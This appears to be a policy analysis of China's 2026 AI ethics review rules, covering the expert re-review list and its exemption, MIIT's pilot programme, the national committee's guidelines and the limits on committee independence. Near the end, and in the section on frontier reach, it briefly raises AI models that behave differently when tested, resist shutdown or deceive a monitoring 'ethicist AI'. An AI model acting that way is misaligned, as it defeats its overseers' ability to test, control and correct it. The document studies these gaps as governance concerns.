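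If the committee approves the project, its decision is only preliminary, because the model falls under the second item on the list. The company must then apply to the provincial authority for expert re-review. A company owned by the central government would apply to the responsible ministry instead. The authority convenes a panel or delegates the re-review to a service centre, and the company's committee makes its final decision after receiving the experts' opinion.

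Under Article 26, expert re-review "may" be unnecessary for AI work that is already subject to registration, filing or official approval, if ethical requirements form part of that approval or supervision. The article covers deep synthesis, algorithmic recommendation and generative AI services. The 2023 Measures had a similar waiver, but Article 26 names the main fields of consumer AI. MIIT's explanation presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

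The exemption could cover most of the chatbots that the list catches. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain that the deep synthesis rules cover text generation, and that providers must file their algorithms if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The list uses much the same test to decide which models need re-review. The provider of a public chatbot influential enough for the list will therefore usually have to file its algorithm too, and the filing can replace the re-review. Geopolitechs states that high-risk projects must enter government-led review, but mentions the exemption only in its translation. It also states that the new system requires companies to provide proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms. The 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement, though another rule or a regulator's practice might impose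 one.

The exemption creates a timing problem. Ethics review takes place before development, while the filing rules apply to providers of a service. Article 26 does not specify whether a company that intends to file later may skip re-review at the start, or who would check that it filed. If the company dropped its plans for a public service and kept the model for internal use, it might never file.

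The committee must review the project whether or not the company uses the exemption. An exempt project also stays on the list, so by the wording of Article 25 the committee should still follow it up at least every six months. If the company later gave the model a new ability that greatly changed the risks, the project would need a new review and, unless exempt, a new re-review.

### How far the rules reach advanced AI

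The re-review list classifies AI by type of use. It sets no threshold of computing power, and no dangerous capability puts a model on it. Much of the debate about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, instead concerns abilities that could cause great harm whatever the product is for. A model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, or might act against its developers' intentions.

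A leading public chatbot would probably still be on the list because of its influence on opinion, but the re-review panel would have no specific duty to examine its hacking skills, and Article 26 might mean that no panel met. A model that the developer used only internally, for example to write code or run experiments, could fall outside the list. The third item covers highly autonomous systems only in settings with risks to safety or health. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so officials could interpret the item broadly enough to cover an autonomous hacking system, but it would be harder to apply to a general research assistant.

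Among the criteria, controllability comes closest to addressing frontier risks. It covers robustness, continuous monitoring and emergency plans, which all matter for an advanced system. But its question about human control concerns users and a system's "basic operation". The 2021 AI norms went further by giving people the right to suspend an AI system at any time and requiring AI to always remain under human control. A chatbot could satisfy the 2026 wording if users can correct it and end a conversation. No question covers whether the developer can shut down a model that is running in many places, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

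The rules have one advantage over checks at the time of release: they apply to research and development from the start, so a committee can stop work on a model before it reaches the public. The criterion on well-being also lets members weigh any serious risk against the benefits. A committee that understood frontier risks could therefore use its powers to address them, but the written rules do not require it to look for them.

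MIIT is working on some of these problems in other ways. According to Beijing News, the ministry announced plans in August 2026 to monitor AI safety risks, run a database of vulnerabilities in AI products and support research on value alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on human values. It did not present this work as part of ethics review, but it could combine the two without rewriting the 2026 AI Measures, because Article 21 allows MIIT and MOST to change the list as needed.

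### The pilot programme

On 9 May 2026, MIIT started a pilot programme to put the rules into practice. It began in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua cited algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for the programme and did not mention dangerous capabilities.

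SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* sets out the details. Each province nominated one or two cities, and the programme ran from 1 June to 30 November. It had four tasks:

1. Write provincial rules for review and coordinate the departments of each city.
2. Set up ethics committees and service centres.
3. Review real AI projects, hold expert re-reviews of listed work, and turn methods that prove useful into technical standards.
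4. Build a network that links central, provincial and city authorities to share information, report risks and give early warning.

Under the third task, provincial authorities were to hold at least three expert re-reviews in six months. This low target suggests that MIIT expected few cases or little capacity to handle them. The results were to inform changes to the re-review list. The programme as a whole was to produce more than five standards. MIIT also wanted a database of ethics risk cases, which could give committees precedents where the criteria provide no measure for judging a case.

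MIIT tracked progress every month and required a final report from each city. Cities that did well could expect publicity, favourable policies and funding. These rewards encourage local officials to take part, but also to report success. Readers will learn little from counts of committees and completed reviews unless MIIT also publishes how often reviewers rejected projects or required changes.

According to the Chengdu Economic Daily, vice-minister Xin Guobin confirmed at a press conference on 26 August that MIIT was organising ethics review and services in several cities. The pilot period ended on 30 November, and by early December no results appeared to be public. No province appears to have published detailed rules under the 2026 AI Measures either. Some local legislatures are working on broader AI laws instead. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the magazine Outlook, describes these as useful experiments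 that can prepare the way for national rules on AI safety.

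## What the committees have done and how well they can work

The national committee's most visible work is a series of ethical guidelines, which its subcommittees write and MOST publishes. Four of them concern AI or technology that depends on it:

| Published | Subject | Subcommittee | A central rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | Brain–computer interfaces | AI ethics | Participants may withdraw unconditionally at any stage |
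| 23 July 2025 | Driving automation | AI ethics | Responsibility depends on the level of automation |
| 27 August 2026 | AI medical imaging | Medical ethics | A doctor makes the final diagnosis |
| 30 November 2026 | Intelligent robots | AI ethics | People must be able to pause or stop the robot |

Other guidelines cover biology. Under the July 2024 guideline on genome editing, researchers should make new treatments affordable and not think only of the market, according to China Daily's *Guideline sets ethical rules for human genome editing research*. A guideline on human genetic data followed on 25 May 2026.

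The guidelines are advisory. In its notice, MOST offers the brain–computer interface guideline to institutions and researchers "for reference", and People's Daily uses the same phrase for the robot guideline. A committee can still judge projects against the guidelines, and some of the duties they list come from binding rules, such as the medical review rules of February 2023.

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a device. The guideline puts research that restores lost functions ahead of research that enhances healthy people. Applicants must explain the risks to the ethics committee, which also approves what brain data they collect and who may see it. Under the guideline, researchers should avoid devices that replace or weaken human judgement until the technology has proved better than people and society accepts it, so some decisions could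 be handed over to devices later.

The driving guideline divides responsibility by level of automation, from Level 0 (emergency assistance) to Level 5 (full automation) (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*). The human driver is responsible up to Level 2 (Wang, 2025, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*). At Levels 3 and 4, the driver, the developer or the manufacturer may be responsible, depending on the situation. At Level 5, the automated system is generally the main responsible party. Software cannot pay damages, so this rule does little to help crash victims. The later guidelines on imaging and robots make people ultimately responsible.

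### The medical imaging guideline

The imaging guideline covers software that helps doctors read X-rays, ultrasound, and CT and MRI scans. It applies from basic research on algorithms to clinical trials and use in hospitals.

A research team must first get participants' written consent, which they may later withdraw. A committee can waive new consent for old scans if the team has anonymised them, the patients have already signed a consent form, and the medical review rules allow it. The team must also disclose any interests that could distort its results.

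The people who label the scans must follow common standards, and the team must consider whether its data sources are biased. Before sharing sensitive data, it must irreversibly remove identifying details. Teams that add artificial scans to their training data must label them as synthetic and may not use them to exaggerate a model's performance or avoid ethics review.

The guideline defines three measures of performance. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the algorithm detects, specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose an algorithm reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. It flags 90 of those 100, but also 90 of the 900 healthy scans. Its sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, and its specificity is 810/900, also 90%. But its precision is only 90/180, so half its alarms are false.

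The guideline requires these measures to reach a "suitable" standard but gives no figures, so the committee must judge what is good enough. One figure would hardly suit every use, since doctors may accept more false alarms from a first screening than from a tool that helps them decide on surgery. The team must also test the algorithm on different machines, in different hospitals and on different groups of patients, and explain its output well enough for doctors and regulators to understand it.

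When the committee reviews the project, it checks the study design, the sample size, the test records and the right to use the data. After the hospital starts using the model, the committee continues to follow up and should look for "performance drift", a change in the model's performance over time, and for new problems after updates.

Zhang Jun, head of radiology at Huadong Hospital in Shanghai, told Science and Technology Daily that the guideline moved from general principles to detailed guidance. His description is accurate for the guideline's procedure, which gives a committee much more to check than the 2026 AI Measures do.

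### Robots and frontier models

The robot guideline comes closest to current concerns about advanced AI. Gong Ke, a member of the AI ethics subcommittee, pointed out in Science and Technology Daily that a robot's mistake can be physical and irreversible, whereas developers may be able to reverse a software error. The guideline therefore requires developers to keep robots under effective human supervision and to let people take over, pause, adjust or stop them, according to Xinhua. If a robot keeps learning and adapts its behaviour, developers must also define which decisions it may make alone and when a person must confirm its decisions. A major update or an increase in autonomy requires a new risk assessment and, where necessary, a new ethics review.

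These rules go further than the 2026 AI Measures, which address only whether users can control a system's basic operation. But the rules are voluntary and apply only to robots. Gong's contrast with software is less convincing for AI agents, which can delete data or send money without a body.

By early December 2026, the national committee and its subcommittees appeared to have published no advice on frontier AI models. The known guidelines do not address the particular risks of such models. The committee may be advising Party leaders on the subject in private.

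Professional societies have published advice on using DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, in hospitals. *Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains what hospitals should check before, during and after installation. Its advice includes emergency plans and continued monitoring but does not cover the model's wider capabilities.

### Committees in companies and universities

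Soul App, a Chinese social network that offers AI companions, set up an ethics committee on 23 June 2026. The Paper's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026), an article favourable to the company, describes the committee's members and tasks. Tao Ming, the company's chief technology officer, chairs the committee. The outside members include Li Ling, an ethicist at Fudan University; Fang Shishi, who studies internet governance at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences; and Li Qingchuan, who directs a youth research centre in Shanghai.

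The committee's tasks are to set strategy, assess new technology and products in advance, train staff and oversee the handling of incidents. The article mentions no product that it has approved, changed or refused. Soul introduced a reminder for heavy users of its AI companions in March and clearer rules on AI in May, so neither resulted from the committee's work.

Tao also wants to supply the company's AI for companion devices and robots. The robot guideline forbids developers from optimising for longer use or stronger emotional attachment, which could conflict with a companion business's commercial interests. The executive in charge of the company's technology would then chair the review of that technology.

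Universities have more experience, though mostly in medicine. The Suzhou Institute for Advanced Research, part of the University of Science and Technology of China, has extended review to AI. Its committee's charter, issued on 17 April 2026, requires staff to apply for review before starting teaching or research projects that involve AI ethics. The charter lists the 2021 AI norms among its sources but not the 2026 AI Measures, which did not exist when the institute's leaders approved the text in January.

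These examples may not be typical. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2024, without giving figures, that most research institutes and companies working on AI and other emerging technologies had no ethics committee, and that some organisations knew of the duty but avoided it. The 2026 rules may have changed this.

### The missing numbers

MOST does not appear to have published how many committees have registered on its platform, how many projects they have reviewed or how many they have refused. There appears to be no public case of a committee stopping an AI project, or of an authority punishing a company for skipping AI ethics review. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures requires committees to publish their rules and procedures but does not mention individual decisions.

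The lack of known refusals is hard to interpret. Committees may improve projects quietly by asking for changes, or they may approve nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues feared the latter. They reported that many committees had no time to properly review applications before grant deadlines and simply stamped them, and that some projects received no proper review even after winning funding.

Much of the evidence for this criticism predates the 2023 Measures. Zhou and colleagues relied partly on a study of publicly funded research from 2021 and a survey of 11 provinces published in mid-2023. The problems they list are weak training, more concern for speed than quality, and neglect of projects after approval. These findings explain why the government wanted new rules, but they cannot show whether the rules work. A new survey of reviewers and researchers, or anonymized figures from the platform,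 would help answer that question.

### Independence

Institutions appoint and pay the committees that review their projects, so a member who blocks a profitable product may anger their employer. To limit this pressure, the 2023 Measures require outside members, registration with MOST and expert re-review of listed projects. Zhou and colleagues saw the list and re-review as shifting power from the institution to experts and the public.

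They also saw weaknesses in the new procedure. They thought it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report listed projects, because some would avoid review and others would report late. They were concerned that different panels might apply different standards and that experts might have conflicts of interest. They doubted that self-discipline would be enough when a project was both risky and potentially lucrative.

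Re-review is probably the strongest safeguard, but it covers only listed work, and many public chatbots may be exempt. For other projects, much depends on the outside members. Zhou and colleagues suggested regional committees for small research institutes that have no committee of their own. For AI, the service centres could play a similar role, although a centre that depends on fees would also have a reason to please its clients.

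### Skills and standards

Liu Junrong, who directs a research institute at Guangzhou Medical University, says that medical ethics committees vary widely in ability. In China Science Daily (August 2026), Liu argues that members need professional knowledge as well as ethical awareness, and that a committee without the right specialist should at least hire an independent adviser. Committees face the same problem with AI, and *Exploration of Implementation Paths of Ethical Review in Medical Artificial Intelligence Research* recommends bringing software engineers and computer scientists into reviews of medical AI.

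The government is responding with training and the service centres. Liu Yao, who manages research at a hospital in Hefei, told the same newspaper that AI can also help by finding missing information and inconsistencies, such as a plan for 20 participants when the consent form mentions 200. This would give experts more time for difficult judgements, which Liu Yao thinks they should continue to make themselves.

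Better reviewers would still need standards to apply, and Jiang Xiaojuan complained that ethical principles lack concrete criteria. Jiang also argued that science ethics suffers more from a lack of action than from a lack of agreement, Science and Technology Daily reported. Jiang wants markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, while the government controls the most important problems.

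Officials are trying to fill the gap. The 2026 AI Measures encourage technical means of preventing ethical risks, according to Xinhua, and MIIT's pilot programme also aimed to produce standards. Such work can go as far as the imaging guideline, which specifies what to measure and where to test but leaves the committee to set the pass mark. For a frontier model, even what to measure is less clear. A committee would need to know which dangerous abilities to test for and whether the tests could reveal them.

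### The burden on small firms

A small company may struggle to find enough suitable committee members and pay them. Zhou and colleagues expected such firms to depend heavily on local authorities. They also warned that MOST's platform could duplicate work and increase the risk of leaks, because hospitals already registered research on a health ministry platform and sometimes on local ones. Overlapping supervision could also lead to repeated inspections.

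The paper nevertheless argues that review could save companies money, because an ethical problem discovered late can delay a product or make it worthless. The simplified procedure and the service centres should also reduce costs.

Hospitals offer another model, in which one institution recognises another's review. Liu Junrong supports this for routine, low-risk studies but wants at least a short local review of riskier ones, because a leading hospital may be able to manage dangers that another cannot. Similarly, a service centre can judge an AI system's design, but it also needs to know whether a small firm has the staff to monitor the system after release.

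### Safety and political control

The item on public opinion in the re-review list suggests that the system also serves the Party's political aims. The guidelines on imaging and brain–computer interfaces both forbid researchers to use their work to undermine social stability. This is probably standard political wording, since a tumour detector is unlikely to threaten social stability, but it could matter much more when a panel reviews a chatbot that discusses politics.

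Political control and safety partly overlap. Rules against emotional manipulation, or against passing robots off as human, protect users under any government. A state that fears disorder also has good reason to keep powerful AI under control. But a model that avoids forbidden political topics can still help with a cyberattack, and reviewers who concentrate on political content may miss that risk. The committees are also poorly placed to challenge the state's own use of AI, such as the police surveillance that the MERICS researchers described in 2021.

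### Superintelligence

In a July 2026 report for the World AI Conference, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University questioned whether this kind of governance can cope with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in key abilities. They say governments and companies have tried to strengthen AI ethics by turning it into laws, institutional procedures and computer code, methods that assume people can identify and grade risks in advance. They think a superintelligent system would undermine that assumption, because it could improve itself and change how people think and behave. They add that checks throughout a system's life can easily become "paper compliance", a matter of reports and checklists.

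Their main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and killed himself about two months later. His father sued Google. The authors argue that such risks develop through repeated interaction and that a simple technical fix cannot remove them. An ethics committee could miss harm that develops in two months, because even listed projects may have a follow-up review only every six months.

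The report's proposed remedy is less convincing. An "ethicist AI" would monitor conflicts between people and AI systems, suspend the disputed action and leave the decision to humans, but someone would still have to check that the monitor worked and that a more capable system could not deceive it. Li Lun, who directs an AI ethics centre at Hunan Normal University, also favours building ethics into the technology, and cites the written "constitution" that the American company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. But Li told China Science Daily that the central problem is verifying that a model follows such principles.

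The Fudan report also discusses a more practical framework from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, and sets yellow and red lines for them. Yang and colleagues accept that it works for ordinary AI but expect it to fail for general AI and superintelligence. Ethics committees could still use such thresholds now.

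### A new ethics society

On 27 November 2026, the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics held its founding meeting at Fudan University. The 2022 Opinions had called for such a society to provide academic support for ethics governance. The society's first president is Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mei said it would work on ethical norms and standards, give professional advice and promote training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

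This work could help committees that lack skills and clear standards. The society could also bring AI researchers together with ethicists and lawyers, who have often worked separately. But it is an academic association, and its announced tasks do not include reviewing projects or punishing violations. It is also not fully independent of the system it will study, because its supervisor, the China Association for Science and Technology, was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Measures.
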